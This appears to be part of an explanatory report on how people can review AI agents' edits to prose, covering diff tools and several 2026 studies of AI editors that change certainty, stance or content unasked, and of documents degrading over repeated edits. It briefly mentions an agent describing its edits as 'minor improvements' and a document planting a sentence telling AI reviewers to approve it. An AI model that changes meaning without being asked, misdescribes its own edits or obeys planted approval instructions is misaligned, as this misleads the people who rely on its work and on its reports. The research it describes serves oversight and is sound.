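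Aligning sentences before comparing them can also introduce errors that an ordinary diff cannot make. *CASIMIR* (2024), a collection of scientific papers with their revisions, uses a language-model tool to match sentences and then runs Git's diff on the words within each pair. The tool's developers had reported 99% accuracy, but a manual check for *CASIMIR* found 89.7%. If the software matches a sentence with the wrong one, the word diff compares two unrelated sentences. If it misses a match, a small edit looks like a deletion plus an unrelated new sentence.

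### The amount of marked text

The size of a diff probably helps a reviewer estimate how long the review will take, but it is much less useful for estimating what could go wrong. Git can report how many lines an edit added and removed, and code reviewers often look at those numbers first. Ink & Switch, a research lab that builds writing tools, tried something similar for prose. It found counts of words or sentences more useful than counts of characters, and thought it important to distinguish one big edit from many small ones.

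A word diff can mark more changes for a harmless edit than for a serious one. Changing "The model is not ready for release" to "The model is now ready for release" alters one letter, and the diff marks one deletion and one insertion. If another edit puts the languages in "The tests covered Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, German, French and English" in alphabetical order, the diff marks five deletions and five insertions. Unless the old order was a ranking, the second edit changes nothing a reader would care about, while the first could lead to the release of a model that isn't ready.

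The diff cannot tell these cases apart, because every replaced word costs one deletion and one insertion, whatever the words mean.

### The case for keeping the plain diff

Despite these shortcomings, replacing the plain diff with a tool that compares meaning would be a mistake, because the plain diff has several properties that are hard to get any other way.

A diff in Hunt and McIlroy's format is complete, meaning that it contains everything needed to turn the old file into the new one, or the new one back into the old. Anyone can test this by applying the diff to the approved version. If the result is identical to the agent's version, the diff includes every change to the text. To save memory, Hunt and McIlroy's program compares a short numerical code for each line. Two different lines occasionally get the same code, so the program checks every apparent match against the original files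 to avoid treating a changed line as unchanged.

Whether a word diff shows every change depends on its settings. Git lets users define what counts as a word, and its word diff ignores anything outside that definition. If a user defines a word as a run of letters, the diff will not mark a change from "refused 90 of 100 requests" to "refused 50 of 100 requests". A tool for reviewing prose should therefore compare digits and punctuation as well as letters.

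Plain diffs are also deterministic, so two reviewers who run the same program with the same settings on the same files see the same marks. Git offers several algorithms, which may mark different words when there is more than one way to match the texts, but each accounts for the whole change. Language models are less predictable, and Lan and colleagues list cost, reproducibility and consistency among the problems with using them to label edits. Diffs also need very little computation by comparison. Hunt and McIlroy's program compared files of 3,500 lines in under a minute on a 1970s computer.

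Finally, a diff program can't be persuaded to overlook a change. An agent might describe its edits as "minor improvements to readability", or a document might contain a sentence telling AI reviewers to approve it. Those words could sway a language model that reads them, but a diff program only compares the text of the two versions.

A plain diff lists every change, but it is unpleasant to read, and a complete list is of limited use to a reviewer who stops halfway through. Ink & Switch describes existing diffs of prose as often very noisy, with no good way to see the overall change at a glance. A semantic layer added to the plain diff can sort and explain its marks without removing any, so the reviewer can still find a change in the diff if the layer makes a mistake.

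The plain diff can also help to check the layer. Suppose a language model describes the agent's work on the example as "moved the caveat to the front and softened the claim about long conversations", and has to list the words that each part covers. After a program sets aside the text that only moved, six words remain. The move accounts for "but" and "although", and the softening accounts for "fails", "may" and "struggle". Neither accounts for "most", so the program can show it to the reviewer as an unexplained deletion without interpreting its meaning.

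## How often AI editors change meaning without being asked

The agent's edits to the passage about refusals are invented. How much help a reviewer needs beyond a plain diff depends partly on how often real AI editors make changes like these. Several research groups measured this in 2026, using scientific findings, radiology reports, student essays, social media posts and academic papers, and all of them found changes that nobody had clearly asked for. Two of the results seem to conflict. One group found that models make claims sound more certain, while another found that they retreat from claims the authors had made.

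### Certainty distortion

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that makes a claim less certain, such as "may" or "suggests". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that named a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. The language model Qwen3 paraphrased the report and presented the disease as the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treatment too early.

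Belem and colleagues call this *certainty distortion*: a change in how confidently a text expresses a claim, in a rewrite that should preserve its meaning. Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original text x₀ and a model's version x₁, the difference is

δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀)

so a positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain. The rate of certainty distortion in a set of pairs D is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero:

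CD(D) = E[1(δ ≠ 0)]

Here 1(δ ≠ 0) equals 1 if the certainty changed and 0 if it did not, and E takes the average over D.

Nobody can measure c(x) directly. Older programs that score one text at a time gave nearly everything a high score, so Belem and colleagues estimate δ by comparing the two texts. They ask GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, which text states the main finding more certainly. They label the texts only "Text A" and "Text B", and the model picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. Models are sometimes biased towards whichever text comes first, so they run every pair in both orders. If the two answers agree in direction but not in strength, they use the milder one. If the answers point in opposite directions, they count the pair as a tie.

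To validate the judge, 129 people compared 240 pairs. Their agreement was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance. The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average human answer, while a typical annotator's correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge therefore predicts the average reader's answer better than a typical annotator does, though neither predicts it very well. The distortion rate also counts slight differences the same as clear ones, so a rate of 40% does not mean that 40% of the rewrites would mislead anyone.

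Five models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. The prompts were short, like those an ordinary user might type. This table gives the share of outputs in which the certainty changed:

| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news style | Radiology: paraphrase | Radiology: simplify for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
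| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

The request itself partly explains the high rates for news style, since science journalism tends to use confident verbs such as "discovered". As a rough comparison, the same judge marked 24% of sentences from real news coverage of the findings as changed in certainty. The changes in paraphrasing are harder to excuse, because nobody asked for a new tone and the models still changed the certainty of between 38% and 64% of the scientific sentences.

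Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini and Qwen3 raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama were roughly balanced on scientific sentences, but on radiology sentences GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it. Models might raise certainty more often simply because tentative sentences have more room to become more certain, so Belem and colleagues compared equally large groups of the least and most certain originals. On science, every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences, but the models lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

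Each model also paraphrased the sentences five times in a row, each time starting from its previous output. Most of the change in scientific sentences came in the first round, but certainty kept rising in radiology sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised it in 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and in 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty stayed about the same. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific ones, so the models may have had more of them left to weaken. An agent that works on the same report for weeks has many more than five chances to raise the certainty of its sentences.

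The models in the table are mostly small, so Belem and colleagues tried larger ones on two of the tasks. On the news-style task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of sentences, compared with 75% for Claude Haiku. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 70% and GPT-5.4 changed 46%, slightly more than GPT-5.4-nano. When paraphrasing radiology sentences, Claude Opus did only slightly better than Claude Haiku (27% against 29%). The larger models changed certainty less often in some cases, but none came close to zero.

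Better prompts also helped a little. For the scientific tasks, Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and not change the certainty. Together, these three instructions cut the average rate from 51% to 40% for paraphrasing and from 64% to 42% for news style. The instruction about certainty also removed most of the bias towards more certainty, leaving about as many errors in each direction. Such an instruction is easy to include, but someone still has to check the result.

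The rates were lower for whole documents. When models paraphrased, simplified or summarised 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match, and raised it at least three times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues have not validated this version of the judge against human readers, so these numbers are less reliable.

All these figures cover only changes in certainty, which is one row of the earlier table of meaning changes. A judge that looks for changes in certainty may well report no difference when an edit drops a word like "most". The share of rewrites that change the meaning in any way is therefore probably higher, at least if slight changes count.

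### Edits to student essays

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI editors change an essay's meaning, even when asked to correct only the grammar. They used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised after an expert commented on each draft. To compare AI revisions with the students' own, they had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same drafts under one of five instructions: improve the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct only the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it.

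One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America is not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, instructed to edit for grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready. The edit dropped "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, which no longer supports the conclusion. In a word diff, the reversal would look like a routine swap of a few nouns.

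The models usually saw the expert's comments too, and some of those comments were about content. A model told to fix only grammar may therefore also have seen advice to improve the argument, which would excuse some of the changes. But the comments can't explain all of the changes, because the emotional tone of the essays shifted even more when the models did not see them.

#### The embedding measure

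Abdulhai and colleagues measured meaning mainly with *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts, such that texts with similar content tend to get similar numbers. They computed an embedding for each draft with a small model called MiniLM, then reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with a method that keeps the directions in which the texts vary most, so that each essay became a point on a plot. The students' own revisions moved these points a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them much further and nearly all in the same direction, to a part of the plot that contained no human essays. Minimal and grammar-only edits also showed this effect.

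Abdulhai and colleagues interpret this as a large change in meaning, but style could explain much of it. An embedding reflects a text's vocabulary and formality as well as its claims. If a model gives every essay the same formal style, all the points will move the same way, whatever the essays argue. The models did change the style. In general revisions they cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives, and even in minimal edits they cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. The plot shows the directions in which the texts vary most, and because so many drafts are in the models' style, one of those directions may mainly reflect style.

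Embeddings can also miss a change that matters. Swapping the perks and the cons changes only a few words in a long essay, so the essay's embedding would probably change very little. Both large and small distances between embeddings are therefore weak evidence of whether an edit changed the meaning.

Research on language models' internal representations bears on this only indirectly. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) studied how models represent multiple-choice questions. The size of the measurements depended partly on formatting and the length of the answer options, not just on meaning. But reversing a relation changed the representations late in the model's processing more than renaming the things it related, as one would hope. The measure tracks how the parts of a question relate to one another inside a model, which is quite different from an embedding of an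 essay.

Abdulhai and colleagues got similar results with other embedding models, but those models may respond to style too. To test this directly, researchers could have people rewrite the essays in a formal style without changing the arguments, then measure how far the embeddings move.

They also compared how often each word occurs before and after revision, on a scale where 0 means identical frequencies. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5-mini's exceeded 0.7. The models replaced far more of the wording, but they could have done so without changing any claims. Counts of emotional words are more closely related to meaning. The models' general revisions increased the number of positive words by 37% to 54% and negative ones by 24% to 38%, while the students typically changed these counts by less than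 5%.

The best evidence is the reversed conclusions that Abdulhai and colleagues report. Their study shows that asking an AI to correct grammar can reverse a claim. They write that such reversals were frequent and give examples, but they do not give a count, so the study does not establish how often they occur.

#### The "nearly 70%" figure

In a separate experiment in the paper, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 45 wrote without AI, and 55 had access to GPT-4o-mini, which they could use however they liked. Of those 55, 28 had the model write little or none of their text, and the other 27 relied on it heavily.

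According to the abstract, extensive AI use led to "a nearly 70% increase in essays that remained neutral". The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who had no AI. If 30% of the essays without AI had been neutral, for instance, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. The figure does not mean that 70% of essays became neutral, or that the model changed 70% of people's conclusions. The paper's introduction is easy to misread this way because it describes the result as "a 70% change in the argumentative stance of essays".

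The figure is also weak evidence about editing. Heavy users mostly had the model generate text, so there was often no finished draft to change. They also chose to rely on the model, and people without a strong view about money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write the essay, which could explain some of the extra neutrality.

### Edits to political opinions

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam studied whether AI edits push political posts in a particular direction. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) covers nine models and 13 contested topics. The models were two versions each of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, plus Ministral 3, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-5.6-luna, the only one without public weights. In one task, the models turned a one-sentence argument into a post.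 In the other, they edited existing Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. The researchers asked the models to improve a post, polish it or make it more engaging, with a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning.

Tsirtsis and colleagues scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and subtracted the original's score from the edited version's. Gemma 3 (12B) moved the posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". All these shifts were statistically significant. The other models showed similar patterns, although a few combinations of model and topic had no clear shift.

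The study's main analysis measures shifts in strength, such as a supporter who sounds keener after the edit or an opponent who sounds milder. It leaves out posts that switched sides, on the grounds that users would be unlikely to publish them, but including them gave similar results. The University of Oxford's public summary, *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026), states that the models "consistently changed the direction of posts", which a reader could misread as saying that supporters became opponents.

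These scores also come from embeddings, although here the researchers calibrated them on posts that people had labelled. The software compares each post's embedding with the average embeddings of known supporting and opposing posts, and it classified about 87% of the Twitter posts correctly. But if supporting posts are generally more upbeat than opposing ones, a model that makes everything sound more upbeat will appear to favour every cause. This would help explain why Gemma's edits favoured both Clinton and Trump, which is hard to attribute to political bias.

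Content seems to matter too. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added a conservative viewpoint to the instructions, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and sometimes reversed. A more upbeat post about Trump may strike readers as more supportive, so an edit can change the meaning even if it comes from a general tendency towards positive language.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated how such shifts might spread through a real Twitter network. Each simulated person's opinion was a weighted average of their own starting view and the posts of the people who influenced them, some of which AI had edited. In the most extreme case, the average opinion moved 8.9 times as far as the edits alone would have moved it. This result depends heavily on how the simulation assumes people influence one another.

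*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used human readers instead of embeddings. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another version based on the person's paragraph, their bullet points, or a single number for how much they agreed. The writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but edited it only 23% of the time. About 10,000 readers rated both versions without knowing where they came from. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme and 9.6 points more optimistic than their own paragraphs did.

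Those averages include cases in which the model had only a number and had to make up the reasons. The average change across 20 scales was 10.5 points in those cases, but 4.8 points when the model rewrote the person's own paragraph. Some of that 4.8-point change is welcome, since the scales include clarity. Still, rewriting alone changed how readers saw the writer and the writer's opinion.

In a follow-up study, telling the AI to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the added extremity (6.2 points, against 7.4 without the instruction). Röttger and colleagues then generated several versions and used a trained program to pick the one closest to the writer's stance. This cut the added extremity to 3.4 points, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's version to their own fell from 59% to 49%. Writers seem to like some of the qualities that distort their views, so companies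 that train models to please users may have little reason to remove them.

These results may differ from the neutral essays about money because Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's opinion in some form, whereas the heavy users in the essay experiment could ask for an essay without stating one. A model that isn't given the writer's opinion will probably set out both sides.

### Retreats from the authors' claims

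Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, found models erring in the opposite direction, by making authors sound less sure. They call a change *defensive writing* if it narrows an author's claim or casts doubt on it without support in the material the model had. They asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, so that each paragraph would hold up under peer review. The models were eight versions of GPT, from GPT-4o to GPT-6-astra, plus Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7.

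Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, counted the unsupported qualifications and recorded what happened to each of the authors' claims. In a test with planted sentences, it labelled 97% of the unsupported qualifications correctly and wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary claims and limitations. A claim counts as softened if the rewrite weakens it or limits it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the rewrite states that the claim, as the authors made it, is false or unproven.

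GPT-6-astra softened 38% of the claims, GPT-5.5 28%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude Opus 5.5 12% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 8%. GPT-6-astra also retracted 7.9% of the claims, while no other model retracted more than 1%. When the models had to criticise the paragraph as a peer reviewer before revising it, GPT-6-astra retracted 25% of the claims, GPT-5.5 11% and Claude Opus 5.5 1.2%. One of these revisions changed a sentence crediting a network with better stability into one saying that the authors "do not claim" better stability.

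Many of the retractions were improvements. Two PhD students checked how GPT-6-astra handled 58 claims, in rewrites meant to address a reviewer's likely concerns, against the full papers. Both called 18 of the changes retractions, and they agreed that 13 of these were warranted and one was unnecessary. The added qualifications were less often warranted. Of the 60 that the students checked, from three models, both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

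The model had seen only one paragraph of each paper, so it could not have known which claims the rest of the paper supported. Its retractions may have been right so often because authors tend to overstate their results, and especially their explanations of them. The word "fails" in the example might be one such overstatement.

Defensive writing also gets higher scores from AI reviewers. Two models scored paragraphs that GPT-6-astra had revised for a critical reviewer higher than paragraphs it had only polished. When Liao and colleagues deleted only the unsupported qualifications from four models' revisions, overall scores fell by 0.8 points out of 10, although the deletions may also have removed some useful content. Four human readers found GPT-6-astra's defensive versions harder to read. If one model edits a report and another reviews it, the report may end up with caveats that no person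 wanted.

### Why the results point in different directions

The two studies probably disagree mostly because they made different requests. Belem and colleagues asked for paraphrases, news stories and simplified text, while Liao and colleagues asked for paragraphs that could survive criticism. When Liao and colleagues asked the models only to polish a paragraph, none of them added more unsupported qualifications than the originals had, not even GPT-6-astra over three rounds. Asking for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of review, brought back about 80% of GPT-6-astra's unsupported qualifications.

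The result for polishing does not show that polishing is safe, because the count of unsupported qualifications includes doubts a model adds but not hedges it deletes. A model could remove every "may" from a paragraph while polishing it and still get a perfect score. The models also softened 3% to 11% of the claims even when they were only polishing.

The original texts also differed. Half of Belem and colleagues' radiology sentences expressed uncertainty, so the models had many hedges to remove. Computer scientists usually argue for their own methods in their papers, and they make many confident claims that a model could soften.

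The GPT models also behave somewhat differently from the others, including in Belem and colleagues' data. In news style, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46% of the sentences, raising it in 15% and lowering it in the remaining 31%. Claude Opus 4.7 raised it in 32% and lowered it in 24%. But when GPT-5.4 paraphrased radiology sentences, it raised certainty in 16% and lowered it in only 3%, so even a single model doesn't always shift certainty in the same direction.

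One possible explanation for both studies' results is that a model adopts the level of confidence usual for the kind of text it infers the user wants. For example, science journalism is usually confident, while a paper written with a hostile reviewer in mind is usually cautious. Belem and colleagues suggest something similar but did not test it. They did test whether models strengthen claims they agree with, and found no meaningful link.

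If this is right, a reviewer can partly predict the errors from the request. It makes sense to look for missing hedges and limits after "make this more engaging", and for weakened claims after "make this more rigorous". A tool that looked only for deleted hedges would miss many of GPT-5.4's changes to the news sentences.

### What model judges miss

Most of these studies use a language model to judge whether the meaning changed, and such judges have a weakness. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested it with *planted edits*, which are changes that a researcher inserts on purpose. Each of 80 passages received one change to its certainty, frequency or precision, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models then judged whether the new passage kept the meaning of the original. In one condition, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In another,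 Gemma 4 had reworded everything around the edited sentence, which was word for word the same in both conditions.

The judges approved the changed passages far more often when the surrounding text had also been reworded. DeepSeek V4 Flash approved 12 of 73 passages when the planted edit was the only change, but 60 of 77 when the rest was reworded. In one case it described a switch from "often" to "always" as minor and approved the passage. With a checklist covering certainty, frequency and scope, among other things, it approved only 1 of 78 reworded passages. Belem and colleagues' judge answered a specific question about certainty, which is closer to using the checklist, so it is probably less prone to this error than a judge that only decides whether the meaning is the same.

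In the experiment, Gemma 4 had instructions to keep every fact and qualification while rewording the passages. Kaliutau reviewed 24 of the results and found a possible change of meaning beyond the planted edit in 20 of them.

None of these studies sampled the edits that agents make to real reports and contracts. The models in them rewrote whole sentences, paragraphs or essays, whereas an agent with a replacement command can leave most of a document unchanged. The number of changed meanings therefore depends on how much of the document the agent rewords. If an agent reworded 50 sentences of a long report and changed the certainty of 30% of them, the reviewer would have about 15 changes to find. That rate is near the middle of the range that Belem and colleagues found for paraphrasing radiology sentences. The reviewer would also have to work out which of the changes are too slight to matter.

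## What happens when an agent edits the same document many times

Most of those results come from single rewrites, but a team may have agents update the same report dozens of times. Each edit starts from text that already contains the errors of the last one. In the radiology sentences, certainty was still rising after five paraphrases. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 language models on sequences of 20 edits. Even with the three best models, documents lost an average of 25% of their content, as measured by a score the researchers designed.

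### How DELEGATE-52 works

To grade a long series of edits, researchers would normally have to write out the correct result of each one. Laban and colleagues avoid this by pairing every edit with a second edit that reverses it. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation, and one round trip goes like this:

1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
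2. In a new session, with no record of the first, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them in date order.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original. If the model made no mistakes, they match.
4. The next round trip starts from the merged ledger, including any mistakes, with a different pair of instructions.

Ten round trips make 20 edits. If s is the original document and ŝ is the version after k edits (k/2 round trips), the reconstruction score is

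RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝ)

where sim is a similarity between 0 and 1, which the paper reports as a percentage.

The DELEGATE-52 test covers 52 kinds of document, including Python code, recipes, subtitles, crystal structures and sheet music. The documents are real and fairly short, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model also gets 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it doesn't need for the edits, because real folders contain such files.

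Each kind of document has its own hand-built program for computing sim, which is in effect a semantic diff. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and gives them 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while changing it to 0.2 kg makes no difference.

### Results

The table shows the average scores of six of the models:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
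|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The 25% figure is the average loss for the top three models. The average across all 19 was 50%. The score measures how much of the content survived. The trade newsletter IT Brew, in *Can you block the breach*, instead described it as how often something went wrong, reporting that the top models corrupted data "about one-quarter of the time". One changed quantity can lower the score more than many changed words, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

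GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would have missed much of the difference between them.

Laban and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 versions of the same documents at different lengths. It scored lower on longer documents, and the gap widened with more edits. After two edits, it scored 97% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 90% on documents of 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 English words). After 20 edits, the scores were 91% and 60%. The unneeded files also lowered scores more as edits accumulated. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by less than half a point after two edits, but by 6 points after 20.

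The damage continued beyond 20 edits, though more slowly, and GPT-5.4 was below 60% after 100. Varied edits did more damage than repeated ones. GPT-5.4 ended at 87% after repeating a single pair of edits ten times, but at 67% on the same documents when the edits varied. A model that repeats the same edits seems to settle into a fairly stable cycle, whereas each new kind of edit brings new kinds of error.

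No results seem to have been published for models released since the study. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a later benchmark for edits to Office files, leaves chained edits to future work. Newer models would probably do better, since OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 fell from 94% to 71% within 20 edits, so even a model that looks nearly perfect after one round trip needs to be tested over many.

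### Gradual wear and large failures

The average scores fall smoothly, but individual documents lost most of their points in occasional large drops. Many round trips left a document almost intact, and then one would lower its score by 10 to 30 points or more. Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. These failures caused 86% of the total loss for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and 81% for GPT-5.4.

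Half of Claude Opus's sequences and 62% of Gemini's had no critical failure in 20 edits. The average of 25% therefore combines many documents that stayed fairly intact with others that were badly damaged, and a user who has had ten good edits in a row can't conclude that the eleventh will be good.

The better models' failures are also harder to notice. In the two weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, 70% to 73% of the loss came from missing content, which makes a document visibly shorter. In the two Claude models, only 22% to 27% came from missing content, and the rest came from content that was still there but wrong.

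Smaller losses matter too, at least in prose. Suppose a program scored a report with 200 claims and weighted each claim equally. Changing "fails" to "may struggle" would lower the score by at most half a percentage point. That would count as minor damage, even though the change could affect a reader's decision about whether to use the model.

### Results for prose

Laban and colleagues report that models did worse on natural language, such as recipes and fiction, than on code. Python was the only kind of document that most models handled almost without loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, scored 98% or more after 20 edits in only 11 of the 52 domains.

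Function words such as "the" and "of" are common in prose and rare in data files, so counting them gives a rough measure of how prose-like a document is. For GPT-5.2, documents with more function words scored lower after a single round trip. The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Average scores also differed by category, from 97% for science and engineering files to 90% for everyday documents. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, since each domain has its own scoring program and some may be stricter than others.

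Most of these documents are unlike ordinary reports. Laban and colleagues looked for files that mix natural language with structured data, because a program can extract an ingredient or a ledger entry much more easily than a claim. They had to score fiction with a separate method designed for creative writing.

### Whether round trips resemble real work

Real edits mostly go one way, and many are much lighter than those in DELEGATE-52, where a model might split a ledger and put it back together ten times. In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described the benchmark as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps. It reported a loss of roughly 19% to 34% over 20 edits for strong models, and under 1% on average for Python. According to the note, the benchmark does not measure task success or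 how useful a model is, and commercial products can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools.

Other features of the test make it too lenient. The documents are short, and in about one step in six the model carried out only part of the instruction. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse. The basic mechanism is also realistic, because an agent often starts a new session with the current file and no record of earlier edits.

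The strongest criticism concerns tools. In the main experiment, the model wrote out the whole document for every edit, so it could damage passages unrelated to the request. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running Python, and the average score after 20 edits was 6 points lower than without tools. Simon Willison, a programmer, objected in the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate* that a tool for writing whole files is "just round-tripping with an extra step".

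Willison has a point, because a replacement command like the one in Anthropic's text editor cannot alter text outside the passage it replaces. The models could have made such replacements with Python, but GPT-5.4 relied on code alone for only 45% of its edits. Better tools would probably help a lot with small edits to long documents. They would help less with a request to reorganise a report, which affects nearly every paragraph. They also don't protect the wording inside the replaced passage, so a single replacement could still change "fails" to "may struggle".

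In *The hidden corruption tax of AI delegation*, Danjou argues that programmers solved this problem for human colleagues long ago, with software that checks every change automatically. *PatchWrite* (2026) applies the idea to scientific manuscripts. The AI editor may change only one line at a time, and the system undoes the change if the document no longer compiles or fails a check on its evidence. In one version of the test on 192 editing jobs, about 15% of the accepted changes did not fully fix the intended fault. This kind of check makes an editor safer but doesn't establish that the meaning survived, because a sentence that has lost the word "most" still compiles.

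DELEGATE-52 has a similar limitation. Its edits must be exactly reversible, which rules out requests such as "improve the writing style" or the example's request to make the report read more smoothly. The benchmark therefore measures how well content survives precise instructions, but provides little evidence about what happens to hedges and emphasis.

A general-purpose model would not easily measure how well a document's content survives editing. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate this and compared its ratings with their own scores. The correlation was 0.63 overall, but only 0.47 when the two versions of a document had similar lengths. GPT-5.4 tended to give high ratings to documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors.

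### Chains of retelling

Studies of repeated translation and paraphrase are closer to prose editing. In these studies, each version is made only from the one before it, as in the children's game of telephone.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate short texts from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By the second cycle through Thai, the slabs had only damaged the car, which was now worth "up to" £50,000. By the tenth, a bus had received the fine, in dollars. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

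To measure the loss, Mohamed and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the individual facts in each version against the original text. Facts disappeared much faster in translation through Thai than through French, probably because the models' training data contained less Thai. When the models rephrased news articles in English, with instructions to keep the full meaning, accuracy fell more steadily but still hadn't levelled off after 100 rounds. A stricter prompt reduced the loss in translation, as did a lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At a temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two cycles and then held steady.

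The models had seven to nine billion parameters and were far weaker than current agents, so the exploding car example is poor evidence of what would happen to a report today. But the cause of the drift doesn't depend on the model's size. Each step uses only the previous version, so once a detail is lost, later steps can't recover it.

Drift matters most when it has a direction. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six older models, which had to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They measured each text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity, and fitted a line that predicts the final value of a property from its initial value:

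final = I + s × initial

When s is between 0 and 1, texts with different starting values move towards the same point, I/(1 − s), which Perez and colleagues call an *attractor*. Its strength is 1 − s. For example, if I is 0.3 and s is 0.4, a text that starts at 0 ends at 0.3 and a text that starts at 1 ends at 0.7, so both move towards 0.5.

Attraction was weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing a text, where the model has the most freedom. A text's properties after one step often predicted its properties after 50 steps poorly. None of the four properties measures meaning, and Perez and colleagues did not study certainty. But if a model has a usual level of confidence for reports, repeated edits could pull every claim towards that level, including claims that were correctly stated with more or less confidence.

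### Comparing with the approved version

A reviewer who sees only the latest diff is in the same position as a player in the telephone game. Suppose an agent edits the sentence about long conversations four times:

| Version | Text | Change from the previous version | Change from the approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | It fails in long conversations. | | |
| 1 | It often fails in long conversations. | adds "often" | adds "often" |
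| 2 | It often struggles in long conversations. | "fails" becomes "struggles" | "fails" becomes "often struggles" |
| 3 | It can struggle in long conversations. | "often struggles" becomes "can struggle" | "fails" becomes "can struggle" |
| 4 | It may struggle in long conversations. | "can" becomes "may" | "fails" becomes "may struggle" |

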